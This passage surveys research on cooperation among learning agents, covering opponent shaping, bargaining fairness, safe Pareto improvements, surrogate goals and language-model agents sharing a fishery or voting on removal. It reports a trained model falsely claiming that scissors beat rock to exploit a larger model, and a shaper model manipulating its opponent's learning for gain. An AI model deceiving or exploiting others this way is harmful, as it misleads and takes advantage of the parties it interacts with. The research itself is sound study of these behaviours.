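| B's move | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Payoffs (A, B) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

If A defects by accident in round 3, B retaliates in round 4 while A copies B's previous move and cooperates. The two then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. If A also defects by accident in round 4, both keep defecting and get 1 point each per round until another mistake interrupts the pattern. An agent that sometimes forgives a defection can return to cooperation sooner, but it loses more to a partner that always defects.

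### Judging a partner by results

An agent playing tit-for-tat must see what its partner did and know whether it counts as cooperation. In a sequential social dilemma, it may know neither. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) instead uses the agent's own reward so far, which the agent always knows.

Their method first trains two policies. The cooperative policy comes from training both agents on the sum of their rewards, and the selfish policy comes from training each on its own. Simulated games then show how much the agent earns per step when both sides cooperate (ρ_CC) and when it cooperates with a defector (ρ_CD). The agent sets a threshold between the two:

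T = (1 − α) · ρ_CC + α · ρ_CD

The agent follows the cooperative policy while its average reward is above a threshold T and the selfish policy otherwise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma, where ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, an α of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer calculate a separate threshold for each step and allow for bad luck by using a low percentile of the simulated cooperative results.

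Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees. If the partner follows the cooperative policy, both agents end up with the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average reward below T, the partner earns no more than it would under mutual defection. The agent can also return to cooperation after a breakdown, and a partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward, which they compare to apologising with flowers. However, the guarantees don't stop a partner from defecting just enough to keep the agent's average slightly above T. The agent doesn't punish this, so a more lenient agent loses more to such a partner.

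They tested the method in a game called Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point to the agent that catches it. If that agent leaves it alone, the fish swims across, matures and is worth 3 points to the other agent. Agents using the threshold kept cooperating with partners that spared young fish and soon stopped cooperating with partners that caught everything.

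The method failed when the harm from defection was rare but large. In a version of the video game Pong, a player gains 1 point for scoring and the other player loses 2, so both do best if neither tries to score. In the "risky" version, the other player loses 20 points with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise. The average loss is the same, but an agent that looks only at its own reward may not notice for a long time that its partner is defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared their method with an earlier one of theirs, in which the agent watches its partner's actions, estimates how much the partner gains from each defection, and defects for long enough to cancel the gain.

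| Strategy | Pong: loss to a defector | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating | Risky Pong: loss to a defector | Risky Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 18.4 | −12.3 | 23.6 | −12.8 |
| Judge by results | 4.6 | 3.3 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Judge by actions | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The losses are relative to defecting from the start. In ordinary Pong, judging by results worked about as well as judging by actions and took much less computation. In risky Pong, a partner did better by defecting against an agent that judged by results. But two agents that judged by actions lost 3.6 points each when they played each other in that version, compared with 0.2 for two that judged by results.

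An agent that judges by results can also mistake bad luck for bad intentions. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by rolling one of two dice, only one of which usually produces an even split. If the person picks that die but it lands on an uneven split, the agent will treat them as a defector. People often make the same mistake in experiments. The method also does not protect against an adversary that wants to destroy value rather than gain from it.

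### Learning that anticipates learning

In these designs, the programmer decides in advance that the agent will reciprocate. With *opponent shaping*, reciprocity can instead emerge from learning, because the agent takes into account how its own behaviour changes what others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with a method called LOLA.

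Let θ¹ and θ² be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be the agents' expected total rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²), as if its opponent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase its reward *after the opponent's next learning step*:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η · ∂V²/∂θ²

The step Δθ² is the change an ordinary learner would make to raise its own reward, and η is the size of the step. Because V² depends on both policies, agent 1 can alter the step by changing θ¹. The LOLA update therefore adds a term to the ordinary one:

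(∂V¹/∂θ²) · (∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²)

The first factor measures how changing the opponent's policy would affect agent 1. The second measures how changing agent 1's policy would change the direction of the opponent's learning.

Tit-for-tat can emerge because it steers the opponent's learning in a way that benefits the agent. If the agent always cooperates or always defects, its opponent learns to defect. If the agent cooperates more often after the opponent has cooperated than after it has defected, the opponent can earn more by cooperating. The opponent's next learning update then moves it towards cooperation, which raises the agent's reward. An ordinary learner does not account for this benefit because it treats the opponent as fixed.

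Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Pairs of LOLA agents learned behaviour consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of ordinary learners. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while the ordinary learners averaged −1.98.

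In a second set of runs, Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner. The LOLA agent got −1.28 and its partner −1.54, both better than the −1.99 that two ordinary learners got. Two LOLA agents did better still, at −1.04 each. A selfish designer therefore has a reason to switch to LOLA whether the other side uses ordinary learning or LOLA. A more elaborate version, which assumed that its opponent was a LOLA agent, gained nothing against LOLA. Foerster and colleagues expected that other kinds of adversary could still exploit LOLA.

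LOLA requires detailed information about the opponent's policy. In a grid game where agents should collect only coins of their own colour, LOLA agents picked the right colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's policies, and about 60% when they had to estimate those policies from behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

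In another line of research from around the same time, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents an intrinsic reward for changing what others did (*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The program compares another agent's action probabilities, given what the first agent did, with their average over everything the first agent might have done, and gives a larger reward for a larger difference. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, groups with this reward collected more apples than ordinary learners. One agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movements revealed apples outside a neighbour's view. The reward does not distinguish a helpful signal from a threat, and Jaques and colleagues warned that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways.

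### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's calculations become impractical for large neural networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. Their method uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is for an agent than what the agent expected on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

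A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ

- A¹ₜ is agent 1's own advantage from its current action, as in ordinary training.
- The sum in brackets adds up agent 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent ones. It is positive if the interaction has gone better than expected for agent 1.
- A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage at the current step, so it measures whether the step is good or bad for the other agent.
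- γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. In the derivation, β stands for how strongly the other agent favours actions that bring it more reward.

The added term changes the probability of an action as follows:

| How the interaction has gone for agent 1 | The action helps the other agent | The action harms the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
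| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for its partner, and βγ is 1. If the sum of agent 1's earlier advantages is 2, the new advantage is −1 + 2 · 3 = 5, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the sum is −2, the new advantage is −1 − 2 · 3 = −7, and training makes cooperation less likely.

This works because the partner favours moves that lead to more reward, and agent 1's response affects how much reward a move leads to. If the partner makes a move that benefits agent 1, agent 1 can help the partner afterwards, which makes that move more rewarding and encourages the partner to repeat it. Agent 1 can also make a bad move less rewarding by harming the partner afterwards.

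In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the method produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on how the policies are represented, LOLA's update contains the same kind of product of the two agents' advantages. They further proved that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, which keeps cooperative equilibria stable. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the term will not move agents out of it, so what happens early in training matters a great deal.

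### Language models that learn from each other

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that the cooperative habits language models have from earlier training did not stop them from learning to defect. The researchers trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximised its own reward. The models ended up playing greedily in all three games.

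The most complex of the games was Trust-and-Split, in which two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players each send one message, then propose how many coins to take. Together, they do best if they report their hands truthfully and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins. After ordinary training, the models reported their hands truthfully but asked for all the coins even when they had the losing hand.

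Piche and colleagues trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways: on the copy's own reward, on the sum of both players' rewards, and with Advantage Alignment. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward, own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards, summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards, own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
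| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did best with each other and worst against a selfish agent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were harder to exploit. Against a selfish agent, they scored only 1.3 points less than they would have by playing selfishly. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

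A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2025. They ran the larger model at low reasoning effort and did not train it further. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit it. For example, the Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. When they trained a selfish model against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most.

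The method does not yet work reliably. Two of the eight Qwen training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed answers. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, although the finished model can be used without them.

Garcia Segura and colleagues showed that opponent shaping can be used for quite different purposes. Their method, ShapeLLM, pairs two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, the small model that Tennant and colleagues trained on moral rewards. One copy is an ordinary learner that updates after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, sees a running count of past outcomes and updates only after the learner has updated several times. The shaper maximises its total reward over the whole period, so it can accept a loss now if that makes the learner easier to influence later.

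| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly cooperated less until its payoff was almost the maximum of 4. In chicken, it soon stopped swerving, and its opponent learned to yield. In the stag hunt, the same method led both agents to the outcome best for each. Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict, so the shaper could gain only what its opponent lost.

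The exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma depended partly on the opponent's weakness. The opponent could have earned ten times as much by always defecting, which gets at least 1 per round whatever the other player does. A better learner would probably have discovered this, and a larger model might too. Tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating as soon as the shaper began to defect.

### Modelling consequences without caring about them

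Opponent-shaping agents and prosocial agents both estimate how their decisions affect others, but for different reasons. LOLA's objective uses the opponent's reward only to predict how the opponent will learn. In Advantage Alignment, the weight on the other agent's gain depends on how well things have gone for the agent itself, and becomes negative when they have gone badly. A prosocial agent's weight on the other agent's gain stays positive whatever the other agent does.

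This difference matters most when the other agent cannot or will not retaliate. In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agent got 44.9 points, while a partner trained on summed rewards got 37.1. In a similar game without messages, it got 134 points per round, while a partner that always cooperated got 102.7. An agent that cared enough about its partner would have no reason to take more from it just because it was generous.

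The last row of the ShapeLLM table shows that the outcome depends heavily on the shaper's own reward. In that version, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and it influenced its opponent to cooperate. The bonus worked better than the summed payoffs in their earlier variant. It gave the shaper a reason to resist exploitation, since an exploited shaper got 0 instead of the 4 it got with summed payoffs.

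Agents that shape others' behavior for their own benefit can even produce more total welfare than agents trained to maximize it. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies and investors decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk. They first increased the effect of that spending 70-fold to make the simulation a clear social dilemma. With more than two companies and two investors, agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards failed to find the best policies, while Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high. The agents trained on summed rewards likely failed because each agent in a larger group has more trouble working out how much of the total came from its own action.

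Part of the success may come from a temporary bias that resembles concern for the other agents. Early in training, agents improve faster than their estimates of future reward, so their rewards keep exceeding those estimates. The sum of past advantages is then usually positive, so the added term rewards whatever helps the others, much as training on summed rewards would. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may have settled into cooperation that each has a selfish reason to maintain.

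### Whether reciprocity is enough

If selfish agents can learn to reciprocate, designers might not need to give them any concern for others. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) interprets LOLA's success as showing that self-interested agents with a suitable learning rule can learn policies that lead to the best outcome for the group. The results above partly support this. The selfish model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate even though its reward gave no weight to its partner, and its cooperation did not require goodwill from either agent. Cooperation that depends only on a prosocial weight breaks down when a selfish agent arrives.

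But reciprocity makes defection stable too. If everyone else always defects, defecting is the best reply, and an agent that waits for others to cooperate first may never cooperate. The same problem arises when agents rely on reputation instead of their own experience. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) reports simulations in which a defecting majority led the minority to defect as well, and learners needed some cooperators at the start when the benefits of cooperation were low. Reciprocity is therefore better at protecting cooperation than at starting it, and prosocial agents can help because they are willing to cooperate first.

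Designers can also build retaliation into the rewards. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), agents report their rewards to their neighbours and adjust them by the differences, so an agent that exploits a neighbour loses reward during training. In the prisoner's dilemma, this aligns the agents' incentives with mutual cooperation, even if all the payoffs shift or change scale. However, the method works only if every agent follows it, and a selfish designer would gain by leaving it out.

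Reciprocity is also limited because it protects only those who can reward or punish an agent. In the shared-key test described earlier, the next user could do neither because the agent had already left. An agent that cooperates only because others can respond would have kept the key, but even a very small weight on the next user's outcome was enough to make an agent return it.

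## When ethical agents disagree about what is fair

Agents that care about each other can still end up in conflict because they disagree about which outcome is fair. Mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a *bargaining problem*, several agreements would leave both agents better off than no agreement, and the agents rank them differently.

### One bargain with three fair outcomes

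Suppose A and B can share the gains from a joint project. An agreement that gives A a payoff of a gives B a payoff of b = 4 − 0.4a, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. A can get at most 10 and B at most 4. Three common criteria of fairness recommend different agreements:

- Highest total: the sum of the payoffs is 4 + 0.6a, which rises as A gets more, so A gets 10 and B gets 0.
- Equal payoffs: a = 4 − 0.4a, so each gets about 2.9.
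- Highest product: a(4 − 0.4a) is highest at a = 5, so A gets 5 and B gets 2. This is the criterion John Nash proposed in 1950, and it gives the same ranking as the Nash welfare used earlier.

If A insists on the highest total and B on equal payoffs, A demands 10 and B demands 2.9. No agreement meets both demands, so both get 0, although both would have gained from the agreement that gives A 5 and B 2.

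More concern for others does not necessarily help the agents agree. With a prosocial weight λ above 2/3, B prefers the agreement that gives it nothing. But if B is averse to inequality, even the smallest envy penalty makes it prefer no agreement to that one, because no agreement leaves the two equal. A stronger aversion strengthens this preference.

### The problem of comparing payoffs

Two of these criteria assume that a point for A is worth as much as a point for B. An agent's choices cannot establish this, because multiplying all its payoffs by the same positive number leaves its choices unchanged. B would behave the same if its designer had used a payoff scale up to 20 instead of 4. The table shows how this rescaling would change the recommended agreements, with B's payoffs converted back to the original scale.

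| Criterion | B's payoffs as given | B's payoffs multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 10, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Equal payoffs | 2.9, 2.9 | 6.7, 1.3 |
| Highest product | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |

The product criterion avoids the problem, as does the *Kalai–Smorodinsky* criterion, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. In this example, both give 5 and 2. However, an agent can end up worse off under the product criterion when the available payoffs improve, and adding an option that nobody chooses can change the result under the Kalai–Smorodinsky criterion. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists five properties that people might want from a fairness criterion, and none of the four common criteria it compares has all five.

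The product criterion also depends on what happens without an agreement, because it multiplies the agents' gains over that outcome. It can therefore reward an agent for being able to make threats, even though it is meant to settle disputes fairly. If A could make B lose 1 point when they fail to agree, the recommended agreement would move from 5 points for A and 2 for B to 6.25 and 1.5.

### How agents with different criteria fared together

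Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents meet after their designers have trained them separately. One of their games was a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky. In the ordinary version, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2 if both choose Bach, the reverse if both choose Stravinsky, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Tossing a coin to decide between the two is the natural solution, and it is the best one by every criterion that treats the players alike.

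In the asymmetric version, Bach gives the players 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Each choice can now be defended on a reasonable principle. Bach has the highest total, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, has the highest product of the two players' payoffs.

The other new game was played on a grid with two kinds of coin. Both players had to step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them gained more from it than the other. Each player could collect disagreement coins of its own colour by itself. The players gained the most in total by always collecting cooperation coins, but a more equal arrangement let the player who gained less sometimes take a disagreement coin.

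The agents used a version of the method described in the previous section, which judges a partner by its actions. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximised either the players' total reward or that total minus a penalty for inequality, and it punished a partner that departed from this policy. The table gives results from the coin game. A score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two criteria, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

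| First player's criterion | Second player's criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 0.82 |
| Inequity aversion | Inequity aversion | 0.95 |
| Total | Inequity aversion | 0.12 |
| Inequity aversion | Total | 0.92 |
| Total | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Inequity aversion | 0.91 |

Agents with different criteria failed almost completely when the criteria were assigned one way and did well when they were swapped, probably because the players gained unequally from the cooperation coins. If the player who gains less uses the equality criterion, it takes disagreement coins, and a partner that aims for the highest total punishes this as defection. If the criteria are swapped, each player accepts less than the other would allow, so neither has anything to punish. Different criteria are therefore most dangerous when each agent's criterion favours that agent.

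Agents can also disagree without an explicit criterion of fairness. Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA agents, which anticipate how their partner learns, in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. Separate training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Separately trained LOLA agents did cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The price of flexibility

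In the last two rows of the table, one agent is *norm-adaptive*, meaning that it can follow more than one criterion. Before punishing its partner, such an agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another criterion on its list. If it does, the agent again picks a criterion from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the second player was norm-adaptive and 0.91 when the first was. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no criterion in common.

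The drawback is that a stubborn partner gets its way. An agent willing to follow either criterion ends up following inequity aversion if its partner accepts nothing else. Each designer therefore has a reason to give an agent a short list of acceptable criteria, as in a game of chicken, and if both do so, the original failure returns.

Stastny and colleagues also show that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose two agents follow different norms, and each one's policy would be part of a Nash equilibrium if its partner shared its norm. Each then gets at most what it would have got by adopting the other's norm. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, a player that insists on Bach can get at most 2 against a partner that insists on Stravinsky, and the partner can get at most 1. A policy that does better against several norms must give up this equilibrium property,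 which leaves it open to exploitation.

These agents knew each other's rewards, and their designers gave them the list of fairness criteria. Real agents would often have to guess both, and could mistake another agent's greed for a sincere view of fairness.

### Agreeing on a procedure in advance

Agents that cannot agree on an outcome may still agree on how to choose one. In the bargaining example, they could toss a coin between A's proposal and B's. On average, A would get 6.4 and B would get 1.4, so both would do better than with no agreement. But A would prefer the coin toss and B would do better under the product criterion, which gives it 2, so they would now disagree about the procedure.

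Parties can agree on a procedure more easily before they know which side of a bargain they will be on. Two companies whose agents will meet in hundreds of varied negotiations might both accept the product criterion, since each would expect to gain from it overall. A company that expects to be in A's position nearly every time has less reason to accept it.

*Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (Nallur and Collier, 2019) proposes letting the agents work out the rules themselves. The agents would play a series of different games, recognise each other from one game to the next and simulate the consequences of their actions. They could propose rules of behaviour, which others would accept or reject. Rules that survived across the games and spread to a majority would become the ethics of the agents' society.

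Nallur and Collier describe a design but report no results, and the design has two weaknesses as a remedy for disagreement. The agents' negotiating strength would influence the rules, so a weaker agent might accept an unfair code because it had no better option. Nallur and Collier also expect different groups to develop different codes, so agents from two groups could meet with incompatible norms, like the separately trained LOLA agents. The agents might also agree on rules that people find unacceptable, so Nallur and Collier suggest excluding some rules from the start.

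### Social contracts for games

In *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, Davoust and Rovatsos (2020) ask when selfish agents would voluntarily accept rules that lead to a morally better outcome. Their contract changes a game's payoffs through rewards and fines, and it must meet three conditions. Under the contract, selfish agents must choose an outcome that is as good, by the chosen moral standard, as the best one in the original game. The contract may redistribute payoffs but not add to them. Every agent must expect to do at least as well with the contract as without it.

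If the standard is the highest total, Davoust and Rovatsos prove that such a contract exists for every game. The agents work out what each would get without a contract, find the outcome with the highest total and share the surplus. In the bargaining example, they would get nothing without an agreement and at most 10 in total with one, so A would take 10 and pay B 5. This satisfies both agents' principles because the total is as high as possible and the payoffs are equal. However, it works only if A's payoff can be converted into an equal payoff for B, as with money, and assuming this removes the problem of comparing payoffs.

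The proof needs a small repair. It gives each agent a fixed share of the total payoff and concludes that the best action is then best for each agent whatever the others do. This does not hold in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. Both players would now prefer Bach, but a player that expected the other to choose Stravinsky would still choose it too. The contract therefore also has to fine anyone who chooses Stravinsky.

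For other moral standards, a contract may be impossible. Suppose that in the earlier choice between 3 points each and a split of 6 and 1, the agent that would get 6 decides alone. It will choose the split, which leaves no surplus to share. A contract to help the worse-off agent would have to take points from the other, which would refuse to sign. When there is a surplus, a contract can usually make the outcome fairer, but perhaps only slightly. If the agents would otherwise get 6 and 0.9, and the highest possible total is 7, the contract can raise the worse-off agent's payoff only to 1.

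Davoust and Rovatsos assume that all the agents predict the same outcome without a contract. Bargainers often disagree about this. In chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve and so expect 4 points. No contract can give both drivers 4, because the highest possible total is 6. Software agents might be able to agree on a prediction by showing each other their programs. They would still have to negotiate over the surplus, and someone would have to enforce the result, as with the contracts between language models in a later section.

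### Making disagreement less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents bargain so that every party does at least as well as before, whatever strategies they would have used. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would otherwise happen. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts.

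If both countries send armies to claim the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that rival claims would do no damage and each country would get 1. But if only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both raise armies.

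In the improvement, each country tells its commission not to use its army and to treat rival claims as if each side would still lose 3 points from them. These instructions apply only if both countries give them. The commissions then face the same choice with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same claims, but rival claims now give each country 1 point instead of leading to war. This assumes only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

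A *surrogate goal* applies this idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on attack ads against the business unless Bob leaves the market. Bob could make his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her money. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

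Alice must believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. Even then, she has no particular reason to switch to the harmless threat if the agent cares equally about both. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this would change its behaviour towards anyone who did not know about the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving language models such a goal in 101 written scenarios. They compared how often a model gave in to a threat to burn money with how often it had originally given in to the corresponding harmful threat. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, followed closely by a three-step method. In that method, the model identified a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one and responded to the translation in a fresh context. The three-step method had the fewest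 side effects. In situations where money might burn without any threat, it changed the model's choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

The study used old models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. It also tested only the target of the threat, so it cannot show whether a real opponent would trust the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat, which must happen for Bob to benefit.

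### Incompatible commitments

Binding commitments can prevent bargaining failures, but they can also make them worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each commits before it can check what the other has done, both are locked into demands that cannot both be met.

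One remedy is *renegotiation*, which limits the damage from a disagreement but does not make the outcome fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that bargain as before but, if they fail to coordinate, replace the result with one that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, under certain assumptions this can leave each agent no worse off than if it had given in. In the 60% example, each would get at least 40%. In the bargaining example, A would get at least 2.9, but B would be guaranteed only the 0 it would have got by giving in to A.

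Surrogate goals may also encourage agents to demand more, since failure would do less harm. An agent that expects this may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that each agent should make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part, but the other agent has to be able to verify this. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example with a rule that an AI must never change its goals without human approval. That rule would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when it could not reach a human.

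Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often this happens in 350,000 randomly generated two-player games. They compared Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method with *token games*, in which the players make symbolic moves after committing to a real action and a payment for each possible result. In one version of chicken, a token game changes every payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5. A crash then gives each driver −2 instead of −9, and every other result is at least as good for both drivers as before.

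| | Original method | Token games with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a safe Pareto improvement | 6.4% | 46.3% |
| Games where both players can gain | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| Games where both can gain but prefer different improvements | 0.2% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements possible in far more games, but in most of the games that payments add, only one player can gain. When both can gain, they usually prefer different improvements, so they have to bargain again. Failure in this second round is less dangerous because the players can still fall back on the original game, but then they are no longer protected against its worst outcomes.

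## What language-model agents do when considering others is costly

A designer can give a learning agent an explicit weight for others' outcomes, but a *language-model agent*, a large language model that chooses actions based on a written prompt, usually has no such weight. Unless someone has fine-tuned it on moral rewards, its treatment of others comes from its general training and its prompt. Researchers therefore test how these agents behave in situations where the considerate choice leaves them worse off.

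### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, one of the first such tests. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but a stock that falls below 5 tons never recovers. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody gets any more. As in Commons Harvest, each agent still has an incentive to take more than its share.

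Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in this fishery and in two equivalent settings, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, preserving it for the full twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a rule, the share of runs in which the resource lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

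An early collapse leaves even the greediest agent worse off than a year of restraint would, so poor foresight may explain these failures better than selfishness does. Piatti and colleagues came to a similar view and tried *universalisation*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Groups with this prompt lasted significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which told agents that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount, the sustainable limit. The prompt therefore gave agents both a moral idea and a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate, and the improvement does not show which of the two they needed.

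### Voting on one's own removal

Restraint is not enough when a resource cannot support everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) creates this situation in a harsher version of the fishery. Each of five agents needs 7 units a round to stay in the game, and in the worst scenario the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units, enough for four. The agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and a law can remove a member.

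When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups that could make laws finished without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not, though this difference is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, only 1 group in 40 finished without anyone starving. The agents often proposed removing members, but they passed fewer than 2% of the laws whose ballots named the victims.

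Rehm then tested the vote on its own. Eight models from four developers voted on the same law, which would permanently remove one named agent. Rehm varied the scarcity of fish, which agent the law named, and a short note at the end of the prompt. Without a note, the models voted for their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% of the time when the lake could not feed everyone.

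| Note on the ballot | Votes for own removal when the lake cannot feed everyone | Change in votes for removing another agent, averaged over all levels of scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | – |
| Duty to the community | 91% | +6 points |
| Own interest | 2.5% | +13 points |

The note on communal duty had almost no effect when fish were plentiful and leaving would have saved nobody, so the models did consider whether leaving would help. They showed less concern for a victim. A note saying that the removed agent would not survive cut votes for removal by 10 points, while a note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut them by 28. The models reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, so these reports are of little use in predicting how they would vote.

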